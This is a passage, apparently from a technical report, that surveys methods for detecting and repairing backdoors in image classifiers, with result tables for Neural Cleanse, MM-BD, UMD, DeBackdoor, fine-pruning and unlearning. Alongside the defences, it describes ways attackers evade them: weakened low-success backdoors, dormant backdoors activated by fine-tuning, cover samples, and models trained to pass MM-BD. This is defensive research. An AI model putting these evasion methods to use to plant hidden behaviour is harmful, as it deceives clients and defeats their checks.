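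Tang and colleagues checked this explanation with five models whose triggers spread to different degrees. The further the trigger spread, the smaller the recovered mask was. Once the trigger worked on half of all images, the target's mask was smaller than the masks of at least three quarters of the clean classes. They count this as an outlier, but it doesn't guarantee an index above 2, as the mask of 85 in the example shows. The result suggests that the client's chance of finding a backdoor depends on how widely the trigger works in the finished model, whatever the attacker intended.

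The obvious remedy is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, at a much higher cost.

### When the comparison itself fails

The anomaly index is useless for a model with two classes, such as one that approves or rejects loans. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that it always comes out the same. If the two masks have sizes a and b, the median is halfway between them, and both are |a − b|/2 away from it. The MAD is then also |a − b|/2, which cancels out and leaves

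1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

A mask of one pixel would pass.

The index is hardly more reliable with three classes. With invented mask sizes of 95, 100 and 101, the class with the smallest mask has an index of 3.4 and looks like the target of a backdoor. With sizes of 30, 100 and 160, the class with the smallest mask has an index of 0.8 and passes. A client with so few classes should ignore the index and look at the masks themselves.

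A small mask can also appear without a backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 model examined in *Pick your Poison* (2023), *Neural Cleanse* recovered a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model answer "airplane". A photograph of a dog with a small aeroplane pasted into it does contain an aeroplane, so a model without a backdoor could give the same answer. Tao and colleagues found natural weaknesses in honestly trained models that can raise the same alarm without looking like anything recognisable.

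The search can also fail to find the smallest mask, because gradient descent stops where no small change improves the result, even if a very different sticker would be much better. *Pick your Poison* notes that this can make *Neural Cleanse* miss the patch triggers it was designed to find. Qiu and colleagues saw poor results on large networks with 19 to 152 layers. They compared a clean and a backdoored model for each of four network designs on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs. The test separated the two models correctly in only one of the eight comparisons, passed both in five and flagged both in two. One pair per comparison is a small sample, but the method should have caught these backdoors, since they were all-to-one and the trigger covered only 3.5% of the image.

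The index can become unreliable when an attacker plants many all-to-one backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger and target. On the road signs, this happened once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered triggers that looked much like the originals, so a client should look at the recovered pictures for every class, including those that passed. The client can also paste each picture onto held-out images and record the results by true class, as it would with a guessed sticker.

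### Looking for a class that can win by too much

*Neural Cleanse* needs clean images and assumes that the trigger is a sticker. Its formula doesn't describe a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. The MM-BD method of Wang, Xiang and colleagues needs no images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form. It finds the largest lead that each class c can have over its strongest rival:

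r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the network's score for class c, and x can be any image, even a meaningless one. The client starts from 30 images of random noise, changes the pixels of each to increase the lead, and keeps the best result. The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large lead. Real speed-limit signs vary in size, angle and lighting, but the trigger is almost the same in every poisoned image, so the network learns to react to it very strongly.

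A simple case shows where the extra lead comes from. Suppose that each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c · x, and that the network classifies every training image with a lead of at least τ. The training data contains a stop sign x and also the same sign with a trigger v added, labelled as a speed limit. Then

w_stop · x − w_speed · x ≥ τ

w_speed · (x + v) − w_stop · (x + v) ≥ τ

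Adding the two lines gives

w_speed · v − w_stop · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the stop sign's lead of τ and then put the target class ahead by another τ. Without a stop sign underneath, the trigger therefore puts the target class ahead of "stop" by at least 2τ.

With a single source class, this argument applies only to the lead over "stop". The detector measures the lead over the highest-scoring other class, which may not be "stop", so the guarantee is weaker for a one-to-one backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The table shows how often MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified its target, with each figure based on 30 models.

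| Trigger | One source class | Nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch from *BadNets* | 90.0% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% |
| Small blended patch | 86.7% | 100% |
| One changed pixel | 83.3% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The single-source results are still good, but these backdoors had no cover samples and probably worked on other classes too. The results are therefore weak evidence about backdoors that work only on their source class, the kind that defeated *Neural Cleanse* in the road-sign test.

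To decide whether the largest lead is suspicious, MM-BD fits a distribution to the leads of the other K − 1 classes and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where H(r) is the probability that a clean class has a lead below r. It flags the model if p is below 0.05. Suppose that a clean class would stay below the observed lead 99% of the time. With ten classes, p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, and the model passes. The formula allows for the fact that the largest of many values is always fairly extreme, which the fixed threshold in *Neural Cleanse* does not.

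However, nine leads are very few for estimating a distribution. On CIFAR-10, the method wrongly flagged 11.3% of clean models instead of the intended 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but also reduced detection from 91.3% to 82.3%. A clean model can also fail the test if its training data had far more images of one class than of the others.

MM-BD still tests whether one class stands out from the rest, so an all-to-all backdoor defeats it too. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that the leads in such models were clearly larger than those in clean models. Detecting a backdoor from this difference requires a threshold set using clean models of the same kind, which most clients don't have. Their experiment also gave each pair of classes its own trigger, unlike a standard all-to-all attack. They also showed that a trainer who knows about the test can train a model to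 pass it, though this takes extra computing and reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Faster tests

MM-BD took 27 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. The detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes about 13 milliseconds. It uses no images and instead feeds random numbers into the last part of the network, which turns the representation into a label. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of representations that the network assigns to the target class, so more of the random inputs land there or produce a strong response for that class. The client flags the model if the response for one class is too strong.

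Their detector, HTell, caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. In a smaller comparison by the same team, MM-BD caught only 35.1% of backdoors, so MM-BD's 2022 results may not carry over to other networks and attacks. If backdoors were rare, say one model in 100, then even with HTell's low rate of false alarms, only about a third of the models it flagged would have one.

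The speed also depends on settings that Yu and colleagues chose beforehand for each network design, using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. A client who can't afford to train even one model couldn't do this, but a public model library or a testing firm could choose the settings once for each common design.

It is also unclear how well HTell would find a narrow backdoor. The benchmark covers all-to-one attacks, all-to-all attacks, and attacks whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels, but it doesn't list one-to-one attacks. All of its backdoors had high attack success rates. In a separate test with patch triggers, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 43 of 48 at 1%.

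### Backdoors that usually fail

An attacker may not need a trigger that works every time. Experiments with MM-BD suggested that this could be a problem for detectors. For one type of attack, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten models at each of four poisoning rates.

| Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|
| 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

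Those success rates were low because the attacks used too little poisoned data. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (ASR stands for attack success rate), Riaz and Yu (2026) studied a malicious supplier who deliberately weakens an all-to-one backdoor before handing over the model. They tested *Neural Cleanse* and three other detectors on models with patch and blended triggers. All four detected the ordinary backdoors but classified the weakened ones as clean. In the weakened models, the mask that *Neural Cleanse* computed for the target class no longer stood out from the masks for the other classes.

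One of the other three was DeBackdoor, a detector by Popovic and colleagues that searches for the trigger with the highest success rate. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger it found scored 0.91 in the ordinary backdoored model, 0.16 in the weakened one and 0.11 in a clean one. On the road signs, the scores were 0.99, 0.15 and 0.10. A client with no clean model for comparison would have trouble recognising the small difference between the weakened and clean models.

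A weak backdoor can still be useful to someone who kept a copy of the model and can check in advance which inputs work. Riaz and Yu also found that images with the trigger took fewer small adjustments to reach the target than similar images did in a clean model. This is a more limited threat than a sticker that works for anybody. An attacker with a copy of the model can often find adjustments that make a clean model misclassify images too, so the backdoor mainly makes that easier. Their comparison of the four detectors gives only one verdict for each setting, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would miss such backdoors across many models.

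When a search pools all the classes, a weak all-to-one backdoor can look much like a perfect one-to-one backdoor. With ten equally common classes, an all-to-one trigger that works 11.1% of the time changes the model's output on as many images as a perfect one-to-one trigger. Separating the images by true class reveals the difference, because the one-to-one trigger works on every image from one class, while the weak trigger fails on most images from every class.

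## Searching pair by pair for a narrower backdoor

A client can also search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. For example, it can look for a sticker that makes the model classify stop signs as speed limits, then one that does the same for yield signs, rather than a single sticker that works on every other sign. This can expose even a perfect one-to-one backdoor, because the attacker's own trigger is a small pattern that works on one of these pairs. However, it requires many more searches and carries a higher risk of false alarms.

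### One search for each pair

PT-RED, the method described in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, works this way. For a source class s and a target class t, it looks for the smallest change v for which

share of images x from s with f(x + v) = t ≥ π

where π is, for example, 80%. The search starts with no change at all. It then adjusts the pixels a little at a time to make t more likely, and stops when enough images have switched. The change can touch every pixel, which suits faint triggers that cover the whole picture. The mask in *Neural Cleanse* suits stickers better, and it can also be fitted to one source class at a time. A client who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect should run both searches.

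With ten classes, the result is 90 trigger sizes. PT-RED takes their reciprocals, so that a small trigger becomes a large number r. It sets aside the nine largest, because an attack on a single target class can involve at most nine pairs, and fits a distribution to the other 81. The final test has the same form as the one in MM-BD, but covers 90 pairs:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^90

where G(r) is the probability that an honest pair has a value below r. The client again rejects the model if p is below 0.05.

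PT-RED also corrects for classes that the model confuses anyway. If the model already labels some dogs as cats, a smaller change is enough to reach 80%. The method estimates how large a change would have caused the existing confusion and adds that to the size of the trigger.

### What the extra searches cost

Xiang and colleagues, whose method also searches every pair, needed 0.3 hours on one graphics card for the 90 pairs of a CIFAR-10 model and 2.5 hours for the 1,806 pairs of a road-sign model. Searching a model with ten classes of larger photographs, 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32, took 4.3 hours, so image size can matter more than the number of classes. At that speed, about 172 seconds per pair, a model with 1,000 classes would take more than five years.

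Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* by leaving some searches unfinished. Their method, K-Arm, sets up one search for each target class and one for each pair of source and target classes, which makes 100 searches for ten classes and 1,849 for 43. It chooses among them like a gambler trying to find the best slot machine while paying for every pull. K-Arm runs every search for two rounds, then continues only one search in each later round, usually one whose trigger is small and still shrinking. The choice is partly random, so that a search that started poorly can still be continued.

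Returning to candidates that looked weak at first matters because early results can be misleading. In one backdoored model, the trigger for the real target class stayed larger than many of the others until the fifth round. The shortcut in *Neural Cleanse*, which stops most searches after ten steps, would have dropped that class. On the TrojAI models that Shen and colleagues tested, the shortcut gave the right verdict only 58% of the time.

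K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. The client therefore has to choose the size threshold, which is difficult without other models known to be clean or backdoored.

*L-RED* (2020) instead saves time by running one search per target class and learning during the search how much weight to give each source class. In ten models with a backdoor from class 1 to class 2, it also gave some weight to classes 3 and 9, where the trigger often worked by accident.

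### Honest pairs with small triggers

Natural patterns that cause an honestly trained model to misclassify images are a bigger problem when the client searches pair by pair. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may make the model classify them as dogs. A search on cats alone may well find this pattern, but a search over all classes at once rarely would, because the nose would also have to make the model classify ships and aeroplanes as dogs.

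Xiang and colleagues measured this problem by computing a trigger for every pair in ten clean CIFAR-10 models and flagging a model if any trigger was unusually small. They flagged all ten models, both with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms and with one meant to give 0.1%. PT-RED, which uses more careful statistics, wrongly flagged 30% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 80% of the clean road-sign models in the same study.

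K-Arm deals with this by also searching in the opposite direction. If two classes merely look alike, there is usually a small pattern for each direction, one that turns cat into dog and one that turns dog into cat. A backdoor that turns stop signs into speed limit signs doesn't make the reverse any easier. In one clean model, Shen and colleagues found a small pattern that turned class 4 into class 20 and a similarly small one for the reverse. The two signs looked alike, and the first pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. This check doesn't help with a two-class model, where an all-to-all backdoor works in both directions by design.

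### Triggers that work on several pairs

Xiang and colleagues' method, UMD, uses a different clue, which is whether a trigger recovered for one pair of classes also works on other pairs. An attack on several pairs uses the same trigger for all of them, so a trigger recovered for one should also work on the others. An ordinary feature need not transfer this way. Adding a dog's nose may make a model classify a cat as a dog, but there is no reason why it should make the model classify a ship as a lorry.

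UMD starts by computing a trigger for each pair, using 10 to 20 clean images per class. It then tries every trigger on every other pair. The transferability from pair a to pair b is

T(a, b) = share of images from b's source class that the model assigns to b's target class when they carry the trigger recovered for a

For instance, the client takes the trigger that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, adds it to images of yield signs and counts how many the model classifies as "warning". Ten classes give 8,010 such counts, but they require no further trigger searches. With ten images per class, running all 90 triggers on all 100 images takes only 9,000 classifications. Xiang and colleagues proved that, for a perfect attack and perfectly recovered triggers, transferability from one attacked pair to another is never lower than from an attacked pair to one that was not attacked.

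Next, UMD looks for a group of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on pairs outside the group. It scores a group by

H = (lowest average transferability between a member and the other members) − (highest average transferability from the group to an outsider)

Suppose an attack has three pairs and the group so far contains two of them, with a transferability of 0.95 in both directions. Their triggers also work on the third pair, with a transferability of 0.90, so H is only 0.05. Once the third pair joins, the first term falls to about 0.90, but the highest transferability to any pair still outside the group might be only 0.10, and H rises to 0.80. The subtraction therefore prevents UMD from selecting only the two best pairs of a larger attack. The method starts with the two pairs that transfer best, adds one pair at a time without using any source class twice, and keeps the group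 with the highest H.

UMD always finds some group, even in an honest model, so it finally checks whether the group's triggers are unusually small. Again using reciprocals of the sizes, it computes

r = (median of the group − median of the other pairs) / (1.4826 × MAD of the other pairs)

This is the anomaly index from *Neural Cleanse* with two improvements. The group doesn't affect the estimate of what is normal, and because the index uses only the group's median, a single clean pair with a small trigger can't cause a false alarm by itself.

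The threshold for r rises with the number N of other pairs:

threshold = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If N honest values followed a normal distribution, the largest would exceed this threshold only 5% of the time. With ten classes and a group of two, N is 88 and the threshold is about 3.2. With 43 classes and a group of 36, N is 1,770 and the threshold is about 4.0. The fixed threshold of 2 in *Neural Cleanse* would be far too low for this many values. The largest of 88 honest values would exceed it about 87% of the time.

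Most of the improvement comes from grouping the pairs. A higher threshold isn't enough by itself, because the simple test used the same formula and still flagged all ten clean models.

### How well UMD works

In 2023, Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with several earlier methods, using 20 backdoored models for each kind of attack and 10 clean models for each dataset. Their all-to-all attacks gave every class its own randomly chosen wrong label.

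| Method | CIFAR-10: clean models flagged | CIFAR-10: all-to-one found | CIFAR-10: all-to-all found | Road signs: clean models flagged | Road signs: all-to-one found | Road signs: all-to-all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 40% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 85% | 35% |
| PT-RED | 30% | 55% | 45% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| K-Arm | 5% (fixed) | 100% | 45% | 5% (fixed) | 100% | 75% |
| UMD | 10% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 95% | 100% |

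On CIFAR-10, *Neural Cleanse* flagged clean models more often than models with an all-to-all backdoor, so it was useless for detecting that attack there. K-Arm did better than UMD on all-to-one backdoors, but Xiang and colleagues set K-Arm's threshold using models they knew to be clean, which a client doesn't have.

UMD needs at least two pairs that share a trigger, and a perfect one-to-one backdoor has only one. It still detected eight of ten one-to-one models on CIFAR-10, because the triggers also worked on classes that the attacker hadn't chosen, which gave UMD the extra pairs it needed. On some of these classes, the triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time.

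These models were trained without cover samples, so the 80% doesn't apply to a carefully confined backdoor. UMD avoids false alarms by ignoring triggers that work on only one pair, so it would ignore a perfect one-to-one trigger. A client who fears such a backdoor also has to look at the smallest individual triggers and accept more false alarms.

More clean images don't always help UMD. A trigger that has to work on many images may include real features of the target class and so transfer between non-backdoor pairs with the same target. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with about 15 images per class and halving the number if too many transferability values are high, which for ten classes means more than 180 of the 8,010.

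### Suppressing a class's natural features

Yang and colleagues improve existing searches by removing the natural features that cause many of the errors. A speed-limit sign gets a high score because of its red border and its number. If speed-limit signs are also the target class of a backdoor, the trigger adds to that score. A search that excludes the natural features should therefore find a much higher score for the target class than for any other.

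In an invented model, each class has two weights, one for its own natural features and one for the sticker. An ordinary class has weights (5, 0), a class with unusually distinctive features has (6, 0), and the backdoored class has (5, 3). For inputs of length 1, the highest possible scores are 5, 6 and √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8, so the backdoored class doesn't stand out. If the client allows only inputs with no natural features, the scores become 0, 0 and 3.

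Real networks don't separate features so neatly. Yang and colleagues use a few clean images of each class to learn which of the network's internal features are both sufficient and necessary for recognising it. They then add a penalty to the search when the inputs it produces resemble the clean images in those features. They call this class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) because it pushes the search at right angles to the natural features.

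CSO can be added to *Neural Cleanse*, PT-RED or MM-BD (which looks for the class with the largest possible lead). MM-BD with CSO gave the best results overall. It needs only one search per target class, so it also takes less computation than searching pair by pair.

### Comparing the two kinds of backdoor

Yang and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of detection rates for all-to-one and one-to-one backdoors. For each setting, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored models and ran each method five times on every model. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class. The detection rates are lower than in most earlier papers because the poisoning rates were so low.

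The table shows the results of MM-BD with CSO on CIFAR-10. For every detection rate in the table, the method wrongly flagged clean models in 4% of runs.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate, all-to-one | Poisoning rate, one-to-one | All-to-one found | One-to-one found | Collateral damage, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.1% | 0.1% | 92% | 96% | 54.3% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 5% | 5% | 88% | 20% | 3.6% |
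| Coarser colours | 1% | 1% | 36% | 36% | 2.5% |
| Faint chessboard | 0.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 78% | 58.4% |
| One changed pixel | 0.5% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 36.4% |
| Small blended patch | 5% | 2% | 100% | 84% | 41.8% |
| Noise that depends on the image | 5% | 3% | 84% | 48% | 26.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that one-to-one attacks are consistently harder to detect at similar poisoning rates. That is too strong. Only the first three triggers have the same poisoning rate in both attacks, and they give three different answers. The warped image supports the claim, the coarser colours show no difference, and the patch was found slightly more often in the one-to-one attack. (The gap of four points for the patch is only two runs out of 50, so it may be chance.)

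Collateral damage explains why the search mostly missed the warped image but not the patch. The one-to-one patch also worked on other classes, enough to be more than halfway to an all-to-one backdoor, while the warped image worked on hardly any other class.

Cover samples test this explanation better, because they narrow the backdoor without changing the trigger or the number of mislabelled images. The next table gives results for the one-to-one patch, again with false alarms in 4% of runs.

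| Covers, as a share of the training data | Collateral damage | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 11.8% | 46% |

The method found narrower backdoors less often, but the attack still succeeded on 87% to 94% of triggered images from the source class.

However, collateral damage doesn't fully explain which backdoors were detected. With covers, the one-pixel trigger caused only 4.3% collateral damage, but MM-BD with CSO still found it in 94% of runs. That attack had a poisoning rate of 3%, thirty times the rate for the patch, so the network may have learned a stronger reaction to the trigger. The coarser colours were hard to find even in an all-to-one attack, where the detection rate was 36%, but it rose to 88% at a poisoning rate of 10%.

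The advantage of searching pairs becomes clearer when the one-to-one attacks have covers:

| Method | Clean runs flagged | Small patch | Faint chessboard | One changed pixel | Small blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 28% | 48% | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 12% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28% | 16% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 12% |
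| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 70% | 66% | 94% | 78% |

PT-RED is the only method in this table that searches pairs, and it found most of the narrow backdoors with faint triggers. It missed the patch because it looks for a small change added to the image, whereas the patch replaces part of the image. It also raised far more false alarms than MM-BD with CSO. The comparison leaves out K-Arm and UMD, and its version of *Neural Cleanse* searches by target, so it doesn't show how well a pair search designed for patches would find this one.

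Ten clean images per class were enough for MM-BD with CSO. With only one per class, false alarms rose to 30% of runs, and the method found 44% of the patch backdoors with covers. With 100, it raised no false alarms, but its detection rate was still only 72%, so a client can't eliminate the remaining misses by collecting more images.

Results also depend on the network and the data. Detection of patch backdoors with covers fell to 36% on VGG-16, another image network, and to 20% on a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these two networks. On the road signs, with seven source classes, the method found 92% of patch backdoors without covers and 58% with them. It also flagged clean models in 14% of runs.

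### Searching without the weights

All of these methods use gradients, so they need the model's weights. DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, searches for the trigger with the highest success rate using only the model's scores and about 32 clean images.

The plain success rate is a poor guide, because it doesn't change until an image switches to another label. DeBackdoor uses a smoother score instead,

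score = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the target label's lead over its strongest rival, negative if it is behind, and λ sets how sharply the score rises. A slightly better trigger now gets a slightly better score. The search changes the trigger at random and keeps each improvement. Early on it also keeps some changes for the worse, which helps it escape from dead ends. If the final score is above 95%, the client flags the model. There is no comparison with other classes, so an all-to-all backdoor can't hide by affecting all of them.

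The client looks for a one-to-one backdoor by running the search on images from one source class at a time. Popovic and colleagues compared the results with those of *Neural Cleanse*, mostly using figures from an earlier study. False-alarm rates are in brackets.

| Dataset and trigger | DeBackdoor, all-to-one | DeBackdoor, one-to-one | *Neural Cleanse*, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% (0%) | 88% (4%) | 7% (5%) |
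| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 90% (4%) | 97% (4%) | 2% (4%) |
| CIFAR-10, photo filter | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 2% (5%) |
| Road signs, patch | 100% (0%) | 100% (2%) | 21% (5%) |
| Road signs, blended pattern | 98% (0%) | 76% (0%) | 33% (5%) |
| Road signs, photo filter | 96% (4%) | 74% (4%) | 4% (5%) |

Popovic and colleagues don't report collateral damage, but *Neural Cleanse* found only 7% of their one-to-one patches on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% of those that Yang and colleagues planted without covers. This suggests that the backdoors DeBackdoor was tested on were narrow, which makes its results more impressive.

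The method can find only the kinds of trigger the client specifies, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warping. The client must also limit the trigger's size. On the handwritten digits, a patch of ten by ten pixels can turn another digit into an 8, and DeBackdoor wrongly identified 8 as the target in some backdoored models.

A search for a patch took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, or roughly 30 hours for all 1,806 pairs of road signs. With 10,000 steps and 32 images, one search takes 320,000 classifications, and searching all 90 pairs of ten classes takes 28.8 million. This is practical with a copy of the program, but perhaps not through an online service that charges for each query. Looking for an all-to-all backdoor takes far fewer searches, because every class is a source, so the client can pick one and try only its nine or 42 possible targets.

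### Which search to run first

A client with the weights can proceed as follows:

1. Run MM-BD with CSO, using ten clean images per class. This is the cheapest search here and had the lowest false-alarm rate in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison.
2. Search the pairs that would do the most harm. A carmaker might start with stop signs as the source, which leaves 42 pairs instead of 1,806.
3. Search the remaining pairs with 10 to 20 images per class, once for stickers and once for faint changes to the whole image. Run UMD on the results, then look at the smallest individual triggers as well. If there are too many classes to search every pair, use K-Arm to choose where to spend the time.
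4. Test every suspicious trigger on held-out images of each class, and search the reverse pair to see whether the two classes merely look alike.

A client without the weights can use DeBackdoor. Searching every pair of classes takes 32 images per class, or 320 images for ten classes.

Running several methods finds more backdoors but also raises more false alarms. If one method flags 4% of clean models and another flags 10%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 13.6% of clean models.

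How much a negative result should reassure the client depends on the backdoor it fears. Suppose that it initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor of a particular kind, and that MM-BD with CSO then finds nothing. With the CIFAR-10 detection rates and 4% false alarms, the remaining chance is at most:

| Backdoor feared | Detection rate | Chance left after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
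| All-to-one, patch | 92% | 0.9% |
| One-to-one, patch, with covers | 70% | 3.4% |
| One-to-one, warped image | 20% | 8.5% |

The client has learned almost nothing about a backdoor triggered by warping the image, and should go on to search pairs of classes, if possible with a method that can represent warping. Even searching every pair gives no evidence about a backdoor for one particular photograph, because each search looks for a change that works on most images of a class.

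## Repairing a suspect model and filtering its inputs

If a client's search finds a suspicious trigger or ends without a clear answer, the client can reject the model, try to repair it, or use it with a filter that checks each input. Strong evidence of a backdoor is usually a reason to reject the model, because a trainer who planted one backdoor may have planted another, and a repair aimed at the first can leave the second in place. But a new model takes time and money, and the client may have no other trainer or too little evidence to get out of the contract.

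Repairing every doubtful model as a precaution has drawbacks too. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* that repairing a model without first checking for a backdoor can lower its accuracy on normal inputs, and that the client never learns whether there was a backdoor to remove. A dishonest trainer then risks nothing, while honest trainers' models get damaged. The damage is also hard to predict, because most of the 183 defence papers examined in *SoK* (the 2025 review) don't cover how their method affects a model without a backdoor.

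### Retraining on clean data

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on clean data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) notes that repairs depend heavily on having enough suitable data. A client who supplied the training set can use its own clean copy.

However, clean images don't contain the trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning never punishes the model for reacting to it. For a single weight, one step of training makes the change

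Δw = −η · a · g

where η is the learning rate, a is the output of the neuron that the weight comes from, and g measures how the error depends on the input of the neuron that it leads to. If a backdoor neuron is silent on every clean image, a is zero, and the weights that carry its signal onwards stay as they were (apart from the slight shrinking that many training methods apply to all weights).

In the *BadNets* transfer experiment, the client adapted the US road-sign network to Swedish signs by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the last three layers, on clean images.

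| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the honest Swedish network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored one's by 13.3, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points. Testing on clean images would not have revealed it, since the backdoored network did slightly better on them. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons still reacted to it in the Swedish network. The new layers started with random weights, and training on clean images provided no signal for adjusting the ones attached to those neurons, which is probably why the trigger caused no particular kind of error. The US network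 seems to have carried the random-target backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether one-to-one or all-to-one backdoors survive retraining better.

Retraining every layer works better against some attacks. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite an older backdoor for pre-trained models whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the client fine-tuned the whole network. In their own attack, the supplier leaves the backdoor dormant and the client's fine-tuning activates it. In a network for sorting remote-sensing images into 45 classes, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and on 87% afterwards, even though the client used only clean data and retrained every layer.

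This attack only works if the supplier can guess roughly what the client will use the model for. A trainer knows this because the client has described the task. A client who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its backdoor searches afterwards, though in this case the searches would probably have missed the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* flagged one of five fine-tuned models, and the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

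### Pruning the quiet neurons

Fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor neurons. The client runs clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that activate least, and then fine-tunes the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy. If the backdoor uses dedicated neurons, like the three groups in the *BadNets* network, they should be among the least active on clean images.

Jin and colleagues pruned their fine-tuned model, which cut attack success from 87% to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 92% but raised attack success to 48%. A second repair, which trains the model to imitate a clean one, first reduced attack success to below 4%, but in the worst case it rose to 47% after more fine-tuning. The client should therefore test a repaired model again after any later training, even if attack success was low straight after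 the repair.

One specialised repair method, CLIP-Inspector, did work on models based on the image-and-text network CLIP. It flagged all five backdoored models and reduced attack success to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%. These models all had a single target class, so the results provide little evidence about narrower backdoors.

Repairs also work less well on harder tasks. In the experiments for *SoK*, one of the best repairs was NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. On photographs in 100 classes, attacks still succeeded around 25% of the time on average after this repair. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy. The only method that worked on ImageNet cleans the training data before training starts, so a client who receives a finished model cannot use it. *SoK* describes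 none of its five test attacks as source-specific.

In older work on source-specific backdoors, Tang and colleagues tried two repairs on CIFAR-10 models with cover samples. One used a generative network to clean up the model, and the other compared the model with a copy fine-tuned on noisy data. Over 100 trials, the first lowered average attack success from 76% to 74%, and the second from 98% to 92%.

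### Unlearning a recovered trigger

A client that has recovered a trigger can train the model to ignore it, which is called unlearning. The client pastes the trigger onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, adds some images without the trigger, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, unlearning activates the backdoor neurons during training, so training corrects the mistakes they cause.

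The method worked well on CIFAR-10 models whose class pairs UMD had identified. Whether the backdoor had two, five, eight or all ten source classes, average attack success fell to 11.2% or less, and average clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. Still, 11.2% is more than ordinary confusion would produce, because a model that gets 92% of images right gives any particular wrong label to about 1% of them on average.

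The client first has to know the right pairs of source and target classes. A search for the trigger that starts from the wrong source class finds some other pattern, and unlearning that pattern may leave the attacker's sticker working as before.

Even a client that has the exact sticker must put it on images of the source class. Correctly labeled yield signs with the sticker are only cover samples, which confine a backdoor to its source class without removing it. If the client isn't sure of the source class, it should therefore paste the sticker onto images of every class.

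Ma and colleagues describe a face-recognition backdoor that works for anyone wearing the trigger, but only if they are smiling. Unlearning with unsmiling faces would have the same weakness as unlearning with yield signs. The researchers tested this kind of backdoor against 11 defences, including fine-pruning, *Neural Cleanse* and MM-BD, and none proved robust.

### Six defences against one target and several

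Wang, Tian and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of repairs by type of backdoor. They applied six defences to their CIFAR-10 models, which had from one target class (all-to-one) to ten (all-to-all), at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, averaged over five repetitions.

| Targets | No defence | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | *Neural Cleanse* | Fine-pruning |
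|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
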